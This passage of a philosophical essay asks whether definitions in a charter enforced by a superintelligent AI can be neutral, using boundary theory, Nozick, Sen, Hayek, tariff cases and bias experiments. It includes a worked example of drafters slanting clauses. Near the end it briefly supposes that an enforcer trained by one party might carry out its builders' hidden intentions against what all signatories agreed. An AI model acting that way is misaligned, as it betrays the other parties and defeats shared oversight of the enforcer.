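Useful words that need no further definition are hard to find. "Kill" looks simpler than "harm", but the builders of a charter that bans killing still have to specify whose death counts, and whether someone who deletes one of two identical copies has killed anybody. They could ban something narrower, such as detonating nuclear weapons, which an enforcer could apply almost without interpretation. They would then have to choose which narrow bans to include, and a list that covers bombs but not loss of light favours communities that worry more about bombs.

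The claim that different versions have different winners is less secure, because it holds only for some choices. Suppose the charter forbids dropping any object heavier than 10 tonnes on a neighbour's territory. If nobody plans to drop anything close to that weight, raising the limit to 11 tonnes would make no difference. Some versions are also worse for everybody. If each of the three communities spends 20 units a year arguing over a vague definition of aggression, and a clearer one would cut this to 5, they would all gain from the clearer one. But the claim does hold for many of the important choices, such as whether a community may cut off its neighbour's energy.

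A definition can also benefit some communities without favouring them, just as a referee who correctly disallows a goal helps one team without favouring it. If one version of a definition is correct, the communities that gain from it may only be getting what they are due. So the argument depends on whether anything apart from the builders' preferences could make one version correct.

### Boundaries in nature

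Dalrymple hopes for a mathematical definition of boundaries, which would give nature this role. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), a survey of the research, he considers defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings a far less ambitious and idiosyncratic goal than "human values". Andrew Critch, who worked out much of the mathematics, wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. If boundaries exist regardless of what anyone wants, a charter could define harm as violating a boundary, and the enforcer could find boundaries by measurement.

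The main technical idea is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest. For example, if a woman is in a sealed room and her only link to the outside is a telephone, the telephone calls are the blanket. The weather can still affect her, because a friend may ring to complain about it. But a weather report would not help someone predict what she will do next if they already knew her state of mind and everything she had heard on the telephone.

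Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, gives the blanket a direction. He divides the world into an environment *E*, an inside *V* and a boundary with two parts. The environment mostly controls the passive part *P*, which is what the woman hears, and she mostly controls the active part *A*, which is what she says. At any one moment, the leak inwards is

infiltration = I(*V*′, *A*′ ; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*)

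where the primes mark the next moment. The right-hand side measures how much knowing the environment improves a prediction of *V*′ and *A*′ for someone who already knows *V*, *A* and *P*. If a hidden wire let a stranger's coin toss decide whether the woman's hand moved, the infiltration would be one bit. A perfect boundary has no infiltration and no matching leak outwards. For Critch, a living system has a boundary that leaks little, and makes decisions that keep this arrangement going. His examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a garden fence and a national border.

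Some boundary crossings are harmless on this account. When two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, neither violates the other's boundary, because each acts on its own decision. Critch also suggests, explicitly as speculation, that respect for boundaries tends to emerge in colonies of living systems, since very different beings can recognise a boundary and agree on it. If he is right, the growers, the commune and the objectors might all reach the same definition of harm.

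This seems promising for physical violence, since almost any model would count a bullet through the skin as a violation. Even a commenter on the 2023 survey who doubts that one rule about boundaries could be enough for ethics thinks that different theories would usually find nearly the same ones. But several choices remain:

- **How much leakage counts.** Real boundaries are only approximate. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asks whether the carbon dioxide in one person's breath violates another person's boundary, and when a foetus gets a boundary of its own.
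- **Which boundary to protect.** *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* proposes criteria based on Markov blankets and finds boundaries nested inside one another, some of which include objects outside the person. A member, her colony and the whole commune might each have one. If the colony locks her in, the enforcer can't free her without crossing the colony's boundary.
- **What people need from outside.** The growers' structures shade the commune without bypassing its passive boundary, so they cause no infiltration. Critch does say that a living system needs a sufficiently hospitable environment, but someone would have to decide how much hospitality communities owe each other. Dalrymple agrees that a charter may need to specify clean air and water separately.

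Property is even harder to define neutrally. Suppose the growers move a fence one night and take a strip of the commune's land. The new fence separates the two sides as well as the old one did, so we can measure where the fence is but not who owns the strip. The commenter who asked about breath similarly says that people have to choose the boundaries of property and communities, and that culture, law and custom have produced very different choices, but guesses that natural boundaries may be enough for protecting life.

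A Markov blanket began as a feature of statistical models. In *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that researchers who treat it as a boundary in the world need extra assumptions, and that their conclusions then rest mostly on those assumptions. The paper criticises the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory Critch does not adopt. But Critch also wants his boundaries to exist in the world, so he needs a reason to prefer one way of dividing it over others that leak equally little.

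So nature may narrow the meaning of violence quite a lot, while the definitions that divide land and light stay open.

### Wishes that everyone can have at once

In his defence of Nozick's framework, Bader gives a different reason for preferring one version. He argues that the framework stops communities from imposing their way of life on others but does not rule out communities that want to do so. This is his reply to people who think the framework is biased because it excludes such communities. A community that wants to conquer others may still run itself on its own principles, and its members may prefer it to any other community they could join.

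Bader takes a utopia to be a world that is best for each person in it, so only preferences that everyone could satisfy at once can count towards it. In principle, everyone could belong to the community they like best. But if the objectors want contests to happen nowhere and the growers want them everywhere, somebody must be disappointed. He argues that preferences about one's own community are the largest non-arbitrary set that everyone could satisfy together. On this view, the charter leaves out the objectors' wish about distant contests for the same reason that it leaves out a grower's wish for the objectors to hold contests too, and nobody has to judge either wish unworthy.

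Mark Fowler, an early critic of Nozick, objected in *Stability and Utopia* (1980) that from the communities' point of view the minimal state is "forcing its ideals on them". Bader accepts that any framework imposes its ideals on people who would prefer a different one. He thinks the minimal state is special because its ideals are compatible with everything people might want for their own community.

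That answer may not satisfy a community whose members believe they have a duty to rescue others from error. They could say that rescuing people is their way of life, and that the framework permits every part of it except the one that matters. Bader could reasonably reply that this is still a preference about other people.

Bader's test also doesn't separate wishes about oneself from wishes about others when the wishes concern resources. Suppose each of the three communities wants 150 units from a region that holds 300. Each wish concerns only the community's own holdings, but the region has enough for only two of them. Bader applies the test only to institutions, and he acknowledges that it yields no clear account of property rights. A charter would need such an account to classify the growers' wish to expand as being about themselves or about their neighbours.

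He finds further gaps:

- The argument doesn't rule out killing people who are dissatisfied, because it considers only the preferences of people who exist. Nor does it rule out brainwashing people until they like where they live.
- It shows that nothing more extensive than a minimal state is compatible with every vision of utopia, but it leaves open whether something less extensive, or no state at all, would be better.
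- It defines coercion differently from Nozick's own theory of rights. Suppose a woman signs a contract to stay in a community for 50 years and wants to leave after five. Nozick's theory allows the community to hold her to the contract, and doesn't count this as coercion. Bader's reconstruction of the argument for the framework does count it, because the contract traps her in a community she no longer prefers.

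The difference over contracts is especially awkward because both definitions come from the same book. Nozick's theory of rights suits communities that rely on long commitments, while his argument for the framework suits members who change their minds. Bader gives a good reason for ignoring some of people's wishes about how other communities live, but the builders would still have to choose most of the definitions.

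### What it costs to ignore other people's wishes

Even a well-justified exclusion can have drawbacks. The economist Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) shows this using a very modest idea of liberty, that people may decide for themselves whether to sleep on their back or their belly, even if most of the community is nosy enough to care. This liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too.

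In his best-known example, which Econlib retells, Mr Prude wants nobody to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, while Mr Lewd would most like Prude to read it. The objectors and the growers could be in a similar position. Suppose an old ceremony requires a mask, and only one mask survives, so at most one community can perform it. The objectors think the ceremony is blasphemous, but if someone must perform it, they would rather do it solemnly themselves than let the growers turn it into entertainment. The growers would enjoy performing the ceremony, but they would enjoy seeing the objectors have to perform it even more, and they think it would be a waste if nobody performed it.

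| | Objectors' ranking | Growers' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody performs it | The objectors perform it |
| Middle | The objectors perform it | The growers perform it |
| Worst | The growers perform it | Nobody performs it |

Now compare the outcomes two at a time:

- If the choice is between nobody and the objectors, only the objectors' conduct is at stake, so liberty lets them decide. They choose nobody.
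- If the choice is between the growers and nobody, only the growers' conduct is at stake. They choose to perform it.
- If the choice is between the objectors and the growers, both communities prefer the objectors, so the Pareto principle chooses them.

The outcome "nobody" therefore beats "the objectors", which beats "the growers", which in turn beats "nobody". Each outcome loses to another, so an enforcer that followed both principles would have no best option.

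An enforcer could avoid the cycle by letting each community decide about its own conduct and ignoring what each wanted the other to do. The growers would then perform the ceremony and the objectors would stay out of it. But both communities would prefer the objectors to perform it, so ignoring wishes about other people can disappoint both.

Following the unanimous preference also has a drawback, because the objectors would perform a ceremony they hate and the growers would give up one they enjoy. In a passage from Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Cohen says Sen claims that the Pareto principle endorses an illiberal result here. The communities could try to reach that result by contract, with the growers handing over the mask and the objectors promising to use it. But once the objectors had the mask, they would rather lock it away, so the enforcer would have to make them perform.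 Many people would find that worse than letting the growers perform the ceremony.

A better reply may be to apply the Pareto principle to general rules rather than single cases. All three communities might prefer a rule that lets everyone decide on their own ceremonies, even if it sometimes gives a result that nobody likes best. This reply is more convincing if such cases are rare. The cycle arises only if both sides care about what the other does. If the growers cared only about their own conduct, they would have no reason to want the objectors to perform the ceremony, and the unanimous preference would disappear.

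According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that individual rights can conflict with the Pareto principle even when people understand the same events differently. The conflict over the ceremony can therefore remain even if one side describes it as blasphemy and the other as theatre.

### Effects, reasons and treatment

Whether a charter that ignores the objectors' wish is neutral also depends on what "neutral" means. The political philosopher Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, distinguishes several meanings, three of which are useful for charters:

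- **Neutrality of effect.** Compared with a suitable baseline, the rule makes no way of life more or less successful than its rivals.
- **Neutrality of justification.** The basic reason for the rule does not involve a judgement about how good any way of life is.
- **Neutrality of treatment.** The rule accommodates rival ways of life equally, whether or not they end up equally successful.

Neutrality of effect is too strict a standard. Patten, following the philosopher Will Kymlicka, points out that basic liberties make boring and unpopular ways of life harder to keep going than they would be if people were locked into them. Freedom to leave would fail this test in any charter, because an isolated sect loses more members through it than an attractive city does, but few people would consider that a reason to abolish the freedom.

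Neutrality of justification is too weak a standard. A government might establish the majority's religion because people would then respect the state more, without any view on whether the religion is true. The policy hardly seems neutral, even though the reason for it is. Builders could likewise protect only individual property because it is easier to record, and so leave the commune's store unprotected without making any judgement about communes.

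Patten prefers neutrality of treatment. In one of his examples, a town opens a field to any team that signs up. Many residents want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to hold a game. The town has still treated both groups equally. It would be treating them unequally if it taxed the goods one group needed at 15 per cent and the other's at 25 per cent, even if the tax had no effect on how many people took part.

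A government can treat people equally by staying out of an activity, by providing something nearly everyone needs, such as a fire service, or by supporting different activities in comparable ways. The charter could take the third approach by protecting holdings in whatever form a community chooses to own them, so that the commune's common store is as safe as a private one. This would remove one disadvantage that came only from the charter's wording, though it would not make the two communities equally rich.

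Equal treatment still requires choosing whether to count communities or people. Dividing the region's 300 units equally among communities gives the four million growers 100, while dividing them equally among people gives the growers 200. Patten notes that his view needs a way to measure what the state puts in separately from the results. This is easy when a philanthropist gives two projects the same amount of money. In the charter, both divisions use such a measure, but they give the growers different shares.

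Patten acknowledges that neutrality is "downstream" of a value that is not itself neutral. He thinks people should have a fair opportunity to live by the values they actually hold, and derives from this a duty to treat ways of life equally. The duty is weighty, but other considerations can sometimes override it, and it doesn't cover ways of life that are hostile to other people's self-determination. This approach avoids an objection that Thomas Nagel made to John Rawls, the American philosopher of justice. Some readers took Rawls to be looking for a neutral standpoint from which to derive principles of justice. Nagel objected that Rawls's starting point already assumed an individualistic ideal, in which the best anyone can wish for is to follow their own path without interference.

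This is a better model for a charter than a claim to stand above all values. The builders could accept Fowler's charge that they are imposing an ideal and still promise to treat communities equally within it. The objectors could ask why, under that ideal, a grower's freedom to hold contests ranks above their conviction that the contests are wrong. The builders would then have to defend the ideal, since they could no longer claim to be neutral.

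### Leaving things as they are

Builders who wanted to avoid such arguments might protect whatever each community already holds. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised this idea, which he calls status quo neutrality. His main example is the Lochner era, the period in the early twentieth century when the U.S. Supreme Court struck down laws on minimum wages and maximum working hours. It is named after *Lochner v. New York*, a 1905 case about bakers' hours.

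Bernstein (2003), in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, summarises an influential 1987 article in which Sunstein argued that the main mistake made by judges of the Lochner era was to treat the market order under the common law as natural, when it was a legal construct. Measured against that order, a minimum wage looked like the government taking something from employers, and the lack of one looked like government inaction. But the government had also made the property and contract law that set the terms of the bargain between employers and workers, as Hale had argued in the 1920s. Historians and lawyers still disagree over what the judges got wrong, though Sunstein's point about baselines could be right even if he has misread them.

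A charter that treats the status quo as neutral would also require only the communities that want change to justify themselves. Suppose the growers start with 200 units and the other two communities with 50 each. The commune would have to argue for every unit it wanted moved, while the growers could keep theirs without giving a reason.

There may still be good reasons to keep existing holdings. People have made plans that depend on them, everyone can see roughly who has what, and powerful communities may refuse to sign anything else. The builders can weigh these reasons for choosing the status quo against the reasons for other divisions. Sunstein's argument shows only that they can't skip this weighing by claiming to have left everything alone, not that a redistribution would be neutral.

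### A charge of bias also needs a baseline

The same reasoning creates a problem for anyone who accuses a charter of bias. Suppose the charter gives each community 100 of the 300 units, although the growers have four million members and the others one million each. Whether this favours the growers depends on the comparison:

| What the critic compares with | Growers' units in the comparison | Verdict on giving them 100 |
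|---|---|---|
| An equal share for each community | 100 | No bias |
| An equal share for each person | 200 | Biased against them by 100 |
| What they could have taken by force | 260 | Biased against them by 160 |
| What they held before they began to expand | 40 | Biased towards them by 60 |

If one of these comparisons is better justified than the others, a charter that matches it could be neutral in the sense that matters, so not every definition has to favour someone. If none is better justified, the accusation of bias has no firmer basis than the claim of neutrality. The same charter can then be said to favour the growers, treat them evenly or cheat them, depending on which comparison the speaker uses. So critics can't reject every comparison when the builders claim to be neutral and then rely on one of their own to prove bias.

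A more modest claim avoids this difficulty. If the growers get 100 units under one definition and 200 under another, the difference is worth 100 units to them whatever baseline *b* anyone prefers, because

(200 − *b*) − (100 − *b*) = 100

A community can therefore always ask what it loses under the chosen definition compared with a particular alternative. It needs an agreed way to measure the loss, which is fairly easy to find for light but much harder for the objectors, whose main losses have no unit of measurement.

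This suggests a weaker conclusion. When the definition matters and no version is best for everybody, some community would have done better under a different version, and the builders owe that community a reason. The reason may be a good one. For example, if a charter counts every adult as a person, slave owners do worse than they would under a narrower definition, but nobody has to compensate them or apologise to them.

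Some definitions can still be more biased than others. Suppose people seriously defend only two of the comparisons in the table, equal shares for each community and equal shares for each person, which would give the growers 100 or 200 units. A charter that gave them 150 would be too generous by 50 on one view and not generous enough by 50 on the other. A charter that gave them 280 would be too generous on both, by 180 and by 80. The first charter is open to dispute, but the second is biased towards the growers on every view that anyone seriously defends. The Solarian robots' accent test is also biased on every seriously defended view.

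A weakness of this test is that a community can widen the range by defending an extreme baseline. If the growers insisted on a baseline of what they could have taken by force, 260 units would fall within the range. Someone has to judge which baselines deserve consideration, and that judgement can't be neutral in every sense either. But it can rest on reasons that others can examine, for example that a division should not reward whoever is best at violence. Builders who wanted to slant a charter deliberately could use the slogan that every definition is biased to excuse giving the growers 280 units as easily as 150.

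## How builders could favour themselves without naming themselves

A rule can favour a party without mentioning it. Germany's customs tariff of 1902, a well-known example in trade law, had a separate entry for "brown or dappled cows" that had grown up at least 300 metres above sea level and spent at least a month of every summer at 800 metres or higher. Gottfried Haberler, in *Theory of International Trade* (1936), thought the entry was clearly meant for Switzerland and Austria. Its purpose was to get round the most-favoured-nation clause, a treaty promise to charge each trading partner no more than any other country pays on the same goods. By treating mountain cows as different goods, Germany could cut the duty on Swiss cattle without cutting it on Danish cattle, because Denmark has no land that high.

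Cattle from the French Alps may have qualified too, but the description only had to exclude most of the countries that Germany didn't want to favour. The tariff's length also helped to hide such entries. According to Haberler, the German schedule grew from 230 items in 1871 to 1,800 in 1902 and 2,600 in 1928, and only a few specialists understood it. He thought this complexity let interested parties gain special advantages at the community's expense without the public noticing.

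### Hayek's hope for general rules

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek argued that people who obey general rules are free, because nobody is directing them in particular. The lawgiver names no one and can't foresee which cases will come up. Hayek admitted that a general rule could still be oppressive, but thought this very unlikely as long as the people who make the rule must obey it too and nobody can grant exceptions. He thought religion was almost the only ground on which anyone had ever enforced severe restrictions on everybody.

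These safeguards protect people from oppression better than from favouritism. If a charter gives unclaimed matter to whoever reaches it first, the growers have to obey that rule like everyone else, but it favours them if they own most of the ships. Builders may also know much more than Hayek's lawgiver, because a very capable AI could help them forecast fairly well how each wording would affect each community.

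Hayek knew about the cattle tariff and cited it in a footnote. He conceded that a lawgiver can narrow an abstract description until it fits a single person, and that nobody had found a fully satisfactory test for which distinctions equality before the law allows. He offered two partial tests:

- Most people inside the group that a law singles out should favour the distinction, and so should most people outside it. If only insiders favour it, it is a privilege. If only outsiders do, it is discrimination.
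- The law should improve the chances of people nobody can yet identify. It should not help or harm known people in a predictable way.

The tariff fails the second test, since everyone in the cattle trade could tell whose cows it described. The first test is less reliable. If a charter gave special protection to copies in the growers' contests, and only the copies cared about it, that protection would count as a privilege under the first test.

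Hayek's critics doubted that requiring laws to be general would protect freedom as he hoped. Ronald Hamowy, a libertarian historian, replied that a lawmaker can always "contrive a set of descriptive terms" that fits only one person or group. In *Hayek's Concept of Freedom* (1981), a review of Hayek's book, Hamowy added that a rule can be harsh even if it favours nobody. He argued that a law enslaving every man for two years between the ages of 18 and 36 would satisfy Hayek's conditions, and he thought conscription was such a law. In *Law and the Liberal Society* (1978), he concluded that the rule of law as Hayek described it guarantees freedom no better than broad official discretion does. Joseph Raz thought that the rule of law was only one of many virtues a legal system can have, and that a regime practising racial segregation or religious persecution could in principle follow it more closely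 than a Western democracy.

The political philosopher John Gray once agreed with these critics but later changed his mind. His *Hayek and Classical Liberalism* argues that Hayek's test, which came from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, always involved more than looking for names. On Gray's reading, a rule must not refer to particular people, its makers must be willing to live under it in anyone else's position, and it must be neutral between people's tastes and ideals.

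The second demand would expose a good deal of this favouritism. The growers would have to ask whether they would still accept a first-arrival rule if the commune owned most of the ships. People can't answer that from the clause alone, because they also need to know who owns ships. The third demand depends on what "neutral" means, which is no easier to settle here than elsewhere in a charter. Hayek seems to have moved towards his critics. According to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Hayek's Law, Legislation and Liberty* (2026), he later held that general and predictable laws could still benefit some groups more than others, and that officials could interpret just laws unjustly.

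### Seven ways to do it

The table gives one way for the growers to use each of seven means if they wrote the charter.

| Means | A clause the growers might write | Why it suits them |
|---|---|---|
| A description only one party fits | "Communities whose members travel without life support may license new routes." | Only the growers send copied minds into space |
| The record date | "Each community owns the mines it is working on 31 December." | They plan to open a large mine in November |
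| The unit of counting | "Each mind has one vote." | They can multiply faster than anyone else |
| The threshold | "A loss of light is harm if one structure causes it and it exceeds 25 units a year." | Their structure costs the commune 20 |
| The burden of proof | "A community that objects to a structure must prove that it will do harm." | They build most of the structures |
| Silence on a subject | "The enforcer shall prevent invasion, theft and assault." | The list leaves out blocking a neighbour's light |
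| The choice of interpreter | "Unclear words mean what experienced pilots take them to mean." | Most experienced pilots are growers |

Most of these methods also have innocent uses. A record date discourages last-minute grabs, and a threshold keeps trivial complaints from reaching the enforcer. So a critic can't tell from the form of a clause whether the builders meant to favour themselves.

Some of these methods are stronger in combination. The threshold in the table applies to each structure separately, so the growers could build two structures that each make the commune lose 20 units a year. Neither structure would count as harmful, although the commune would lose 40 units a year in total.

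The burden of proof matters most when the facts are uncertain. Suppose the enforcer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a new structure will harm the commune, and the charter requires 90 per cent certainty from whichever side has to prove its case. The growers may then build if the commune has to prove harm, but not if they have to prove safety. The same is true of any estimate between 10 and 90 per cent. A superintelligent enforcer would probably face fewer uncertain cases than a human court, but some would remain, such as disputes about what a community would have achieved if its neighbour had left it alone.

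A charter's silence on a subject works best for a party that plans something the others haven't thought of. If only the growers know how to collect starlight on a large scale, nobody else will ask for a clause about it. Silence also favours communities that keep inventing things if the charter allows whatever it does not forbid, but favours communities that want to stay as they are if it forbids whatever it does not allow.

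### The growers draft the charter

Suppose there are three million people in all, a third of them growers, and the growers own 60 per cent of the capacity to launch ships. The commune and the objectors own 20 per cent each. A region of space contains 300 units of unclaimed matter. The growers might write:

*Unclaimed matter belongs to whoever reaches it first.*

If every ship is equally fast and finds equally good matter, each community's share will match its share of launch capacity. The growers will get about 60 per cent, or 180 units. If the units were divided by headcount at the record date, the growers would get 33 per cent, or 100 units. Neither clause names the growers, but the first gives them 80 more units than the second.

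The growers could also use the first-arrival clause as an opening bid. After some argument, they could offer to divide half the matter by headcount and leave the other half to whoever arrives first. This would look like a compromise, but the growers would still get 140 units.

The growers could even propose a rule that seems to restrain them. If the commune complained that robot probes could claim whole regions that nobody intends to live in, the growers could agree that a claim counts only if a member of the community is on board. Suppose a copied mind and its equipment weigh one tonne, while a human passenger with life support weighs ten. For every 60 growers who make the trip, the commune and the objectors can each send two people.

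| Rule | Growers | Commune | Objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares by headcount | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half by headcount, half by first arrival | 140 | 80 | 80 |
| First arrival | 180 | 60 | 60 |
| First arrival with a member on board | about 281 | about 9 | about 9 |

A late opening date can also favour the growers. Suppose their launch capacity increases by 10 per cent a year and everyone else's by 5 per cent. If the charter keeps the region closed for 20 years, perhaps to give people time to reflect, the growers will own about 79 per cent of launch capacity when it opens and will get about 238 units under plain first arrival. The delay would hurt them only if they needed the matter sooner.

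The growers could do this without lying, because there are respectable arguments for both rules. First arrival rewards effort, needs no census and puts matter to use quickly. Supporters of headcount can argue that people without ships have as good a claim to space as anyone. The growers could pick whichever argument gives them the most, and they might do it without noticing.

### Evidence that people define terms to suit themselves

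In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to judge an applicant for the job of police chief, who was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated but not streetwise. Participants decided that the job required whichever qualifications the male applicant had, though they did not rate men as better qualified than women with the same record. For a post in women's studies, they shifted the criteria towards the female applicant's qualifications. The discrimination disappeared when participants had to commit to criteria before learning the applicant's sex, which suggests that the shifting criteria helped to cause it.

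Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley had reported a similar pattern in 2004. Participants chose between a candidate with more education and one with more experience for a job at a construction company. About three quarters chose the better-educated candidate when that was the man, but fewer than half did when it was the woman. These experiments are two decades old and used small samples, so the size of the effect may be different today. They are still useful evidence about how favouritism can work, because participants could defend their choice by citing a general criterion.

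People also do this when they judge themselves. In 1989 David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg discussed a survey of about a million American secondary-school students, in which 70 per cent rated themselves above average in leadership and 2 per cent below average. In their own experiments, participants gave themselves flattering ratings more often for vague traits, such as sophistication, than for precise ones, such as punctuality. Listing their own criteria first didn't change participants' ratings, but having to use somebody else's list lowered them. In 2020 Ethan Zell and colleagues combined results from more than 950,000 people and confirmed that people tend to rate themselves above average, though this doesn't show that vague definitions are the reason.

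The experiments closest to writing a charter are about bargaining. In a study published in 1993, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the evidence from a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair represented the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each student guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and privately wrote down the settlement they considered fair. On average, the motorcyclist's side guessed about $14,500 more than the driver's side and put a fair settlement about $17,700 higher.

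Two years later the team tested whether knowing one's side causes the gap. When the students knew their roles before they read the evidence, their guesses differed by about $18,600, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap fell to about $6,900, and 6 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Bluffing can't easily explain this, because the students lost money if they guessed wrongly.

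Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang found something similar among real negotiators in 1996, when they asked the leaders of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania to list the districts comparable to their own. Average salaries on the unions' lists were about $700, or roughly 2.4 per cent, higher than on the school boards', and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. Teachers who compare themselves with richer districts can ask for more, even though a phrase such as "comparable district" seems to have little to do with money.

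None of these people were writing rules for centuries to come, and expert advisers might correct some of the bias. But the builders of a charter would know which community they belonged to before they considered any definition, and knowing their side first is what produced the larger gap in the Texas experiment. The growers might sincerely come to believe that first arrival is the fair rule. The commune would be biased too, so its complaint wouldn't prove that the growers' draft was unfair.

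### Who interprets the unclear words

Hayek thought that laws can rule instead of men partly because a judge "has no choice in drawing the conclusions" that follow from the rules and the facts. Hamowy disagreed. According to the Mises Review (2006), he borrowed from the American legal realists, lawyers who wanted to use the law for social reform, to argue that general rules don't restrict a government's discretion enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* reports that people still disagree about whether a court's final decision is a model of the rule of law or is rule by people, much like any other committee's decision.

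Neyman's idea of settling unclear words by a fair bargain in proportion to power can be tried on the earlier bargain over energy. There the joint gain *S* was 100 and the fallbacks *d*₁ and *d*₂ were 40 for the growers and 10 for the commune, so an equal split of the rest gave the growers 65. To split the rest in proportion to power, one can use

growers' share = *d*₁ + *w*(*S* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)

where *w* is the growers' share of the two communities' combined power. If power means launch capacity, the growers have 60 to the commune's 20, so *w* is 0.75 and they get 77.5. On this reading the growers' power counts twice, because their better fallback already reflects some of it.

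If power means headcount on the founding day, *w* is 0.5 and the growers get 65 again. So the instruction for settling unclear words itself contains an unclear word, "power", and the choice of its meaning makes a difference of 12.5 units. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* does say that the idea would probably need a better specification.

One practical reason to give the strong more weight is that they could refuse to sign a charter that ignored their power. One of Neyman's readers suggested that the rules could be fuzzier with an impartial judge whom nobody could easily sway, but also observed that powerful parties have rarely deferred to such judges. For powers that don't trust a shared system, Neyman sketches another possibility in which a Chinese night watchman oversees the United States and its allies while an American one oversees the rest of the world. Each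 side would have its own interpreter, and Neyman leaves open who would settle their disagreements.

Neyman's advice not to name the United States or China in the rules for amendment is useful if the description used instead can come to fit other countries. "The two powers with the most computing capacity" would let a newcomer replace either country. "Any power that had trained a frontier model by the date of signing" might fit the same two countries forever. The second description would follow his advice but produce the result he wants to avoid, and it might attract less criticism than a clause that named the two countries.

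The same written rules can produce different verdicts when different AI models apply them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models judge whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's model spec, the company's published rules for how its AI should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet judged 48.1 per cent of the responses non-compliant, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. Choosing o3 instead of Claude as the judge would therefore have changed the verdict on at least 630 responses.

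The three judges' agreement scored 0.42, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements came from different interpretations, not mistakes. In one case, the judges disagreed about whether deliberately giving only part of the relevant information breaks a rule about being factual. In another, a response about algorithms for approving loans carried no financial disclaimer, and only o3, usually the more lenient judge, counted this as a violation. Builders therefore couldn't predict every ruling from how strict a judge was on average.

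*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested five models as judges of 56 rules from a written constitution for AI. On many rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in a substantial share of cases. It also found that most of the models read rules broadly unless told otherwise, though this varied from rule to rule. Builders who expected an enforcer to read rules broadly could write their own protections in broad terms, such as "interference with expansion", and write the restrictions on themselves as short, closed lists.

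*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes another study, in which different systems applying the same constitution agreed only 73 per cent of the time. If each decision had two equally likely answers, chance would produce 50 per cent agreement. That study concluded that one can evaluate principles only together with whoever interprets them.

Models probably disagree less often about ordinary cases than about hard test cases, and later models may agree more. Using a single enforcer as the judge would also avoid disagreement. But the builders would choose that judge when they trained it, and the other communities might never learn how a different one would have ruled.

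### What can go wrong for the builders

Builders can slant a charter on purpose only if they can tell who will benefit. Suppose the growers expect to get 60 per cent of the region under first arrival if they keep their lead in ships, but only 20 per cent if a rival overtakes them. Dividing it by headcount would guarantee them a third. First arrival would give them more on average only if their chance of keeping the lead is above one in three. If the region opens next year, that condition is fairly easy to meet, because they need to predict only a year ahead to gain permanent property. It's much harder to guess which definition of "major power" will suit them in 300 years, and a clause meant to protect them could instead protect the community that overtakes them.

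Rivals will read the draft too, and if the commune's adviser is as good as the growers', the commune can make the same table of shares before it signs. It might then refuse to sign, or demand something in return and so turn the advantage into an open concession. Reading the draft protects the commune less well if the growers have secrets, such as a fleet under construction or a new invention. It also fails if the commune's adviser is a product of the growers' own laboratory and shares their view of what is fair.

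Such wording can also fail if whoever enforces the rule considers its purpose. Brazil complained about a Spanish tariff that admitted mild coffees free but charged 7 per cent on the types Brazil mostly sold. In 1981 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main world trade treaty at the time, ruled that all unroasted coffee was the same kind of product and that Spain had discriminated against Brazil. A similar ruling would probably have gone against the German entry for mountain cows.

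But Canada lost a comparable case in 1989, over Japanese duties on lumber from spruce, pine and fir. The panel accepted that countries may classify goods for their own reasons, and held that a country complaining of disguised discrimination has to prove it. Brazil and Canada relied on the same promise of equal treatment. Considering a rule's purpose may therefore help less when the party that suspects a trick has to prove it.

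American courts have treated a record date similarly. In 1910 Oklahoma required voters to pass a literacy test but exempted anyone who could vote on 1 January 1866, and their descendants. The clause didn't mention race, but hardly any Black Americans could vote on that date. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1915 because it could find no reason for the date except to get round the constitutional ban on racial discrimination in voting. Oklahoma then registered everyone who had voted in 1914 and gave most other eligible people 12 days to register or lose the vote permanently. The court struck down this replacement only in 1939.

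A superintelligent enforcer could probably spot such a date in seconds. If it followed what all three communities thought they were agreeing to, it might refuse to give the growers 281 units under a clause that the commune had accepted as a limit on land grabs. But if the growers had built it and trained it to carry out its builders' intentions, it might conclude that they had wanted the 281 units all along.

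## Testing definitions for bias and choosing them fairly

The commune might have caught the clause that gave the growers 281 units if it had tested the wording before signing. Some tests reveal much more than others.

### Swapping names and swapping positions

The weakest test is to swap the communities' names throughout the charter and see whether anything changes. If the charter gives the growers a veto over amendments, the swapped version gives it to the commune, so the clause explicitly favours one community. This test misses every hidden bias. For example, the clause that required a member on board named no community, so the swap doesn't change it.

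Swapping positions is more useful, and on Gray's reading Hayek's test already required it. The drafters ask whether they would still accept a clause if they held another community's wealth, size and beliefs. If the growers had the commune's ships and human passengers, they would get about 9 units under the on-board clause and would probably stop calling it a restraint on land grabs.

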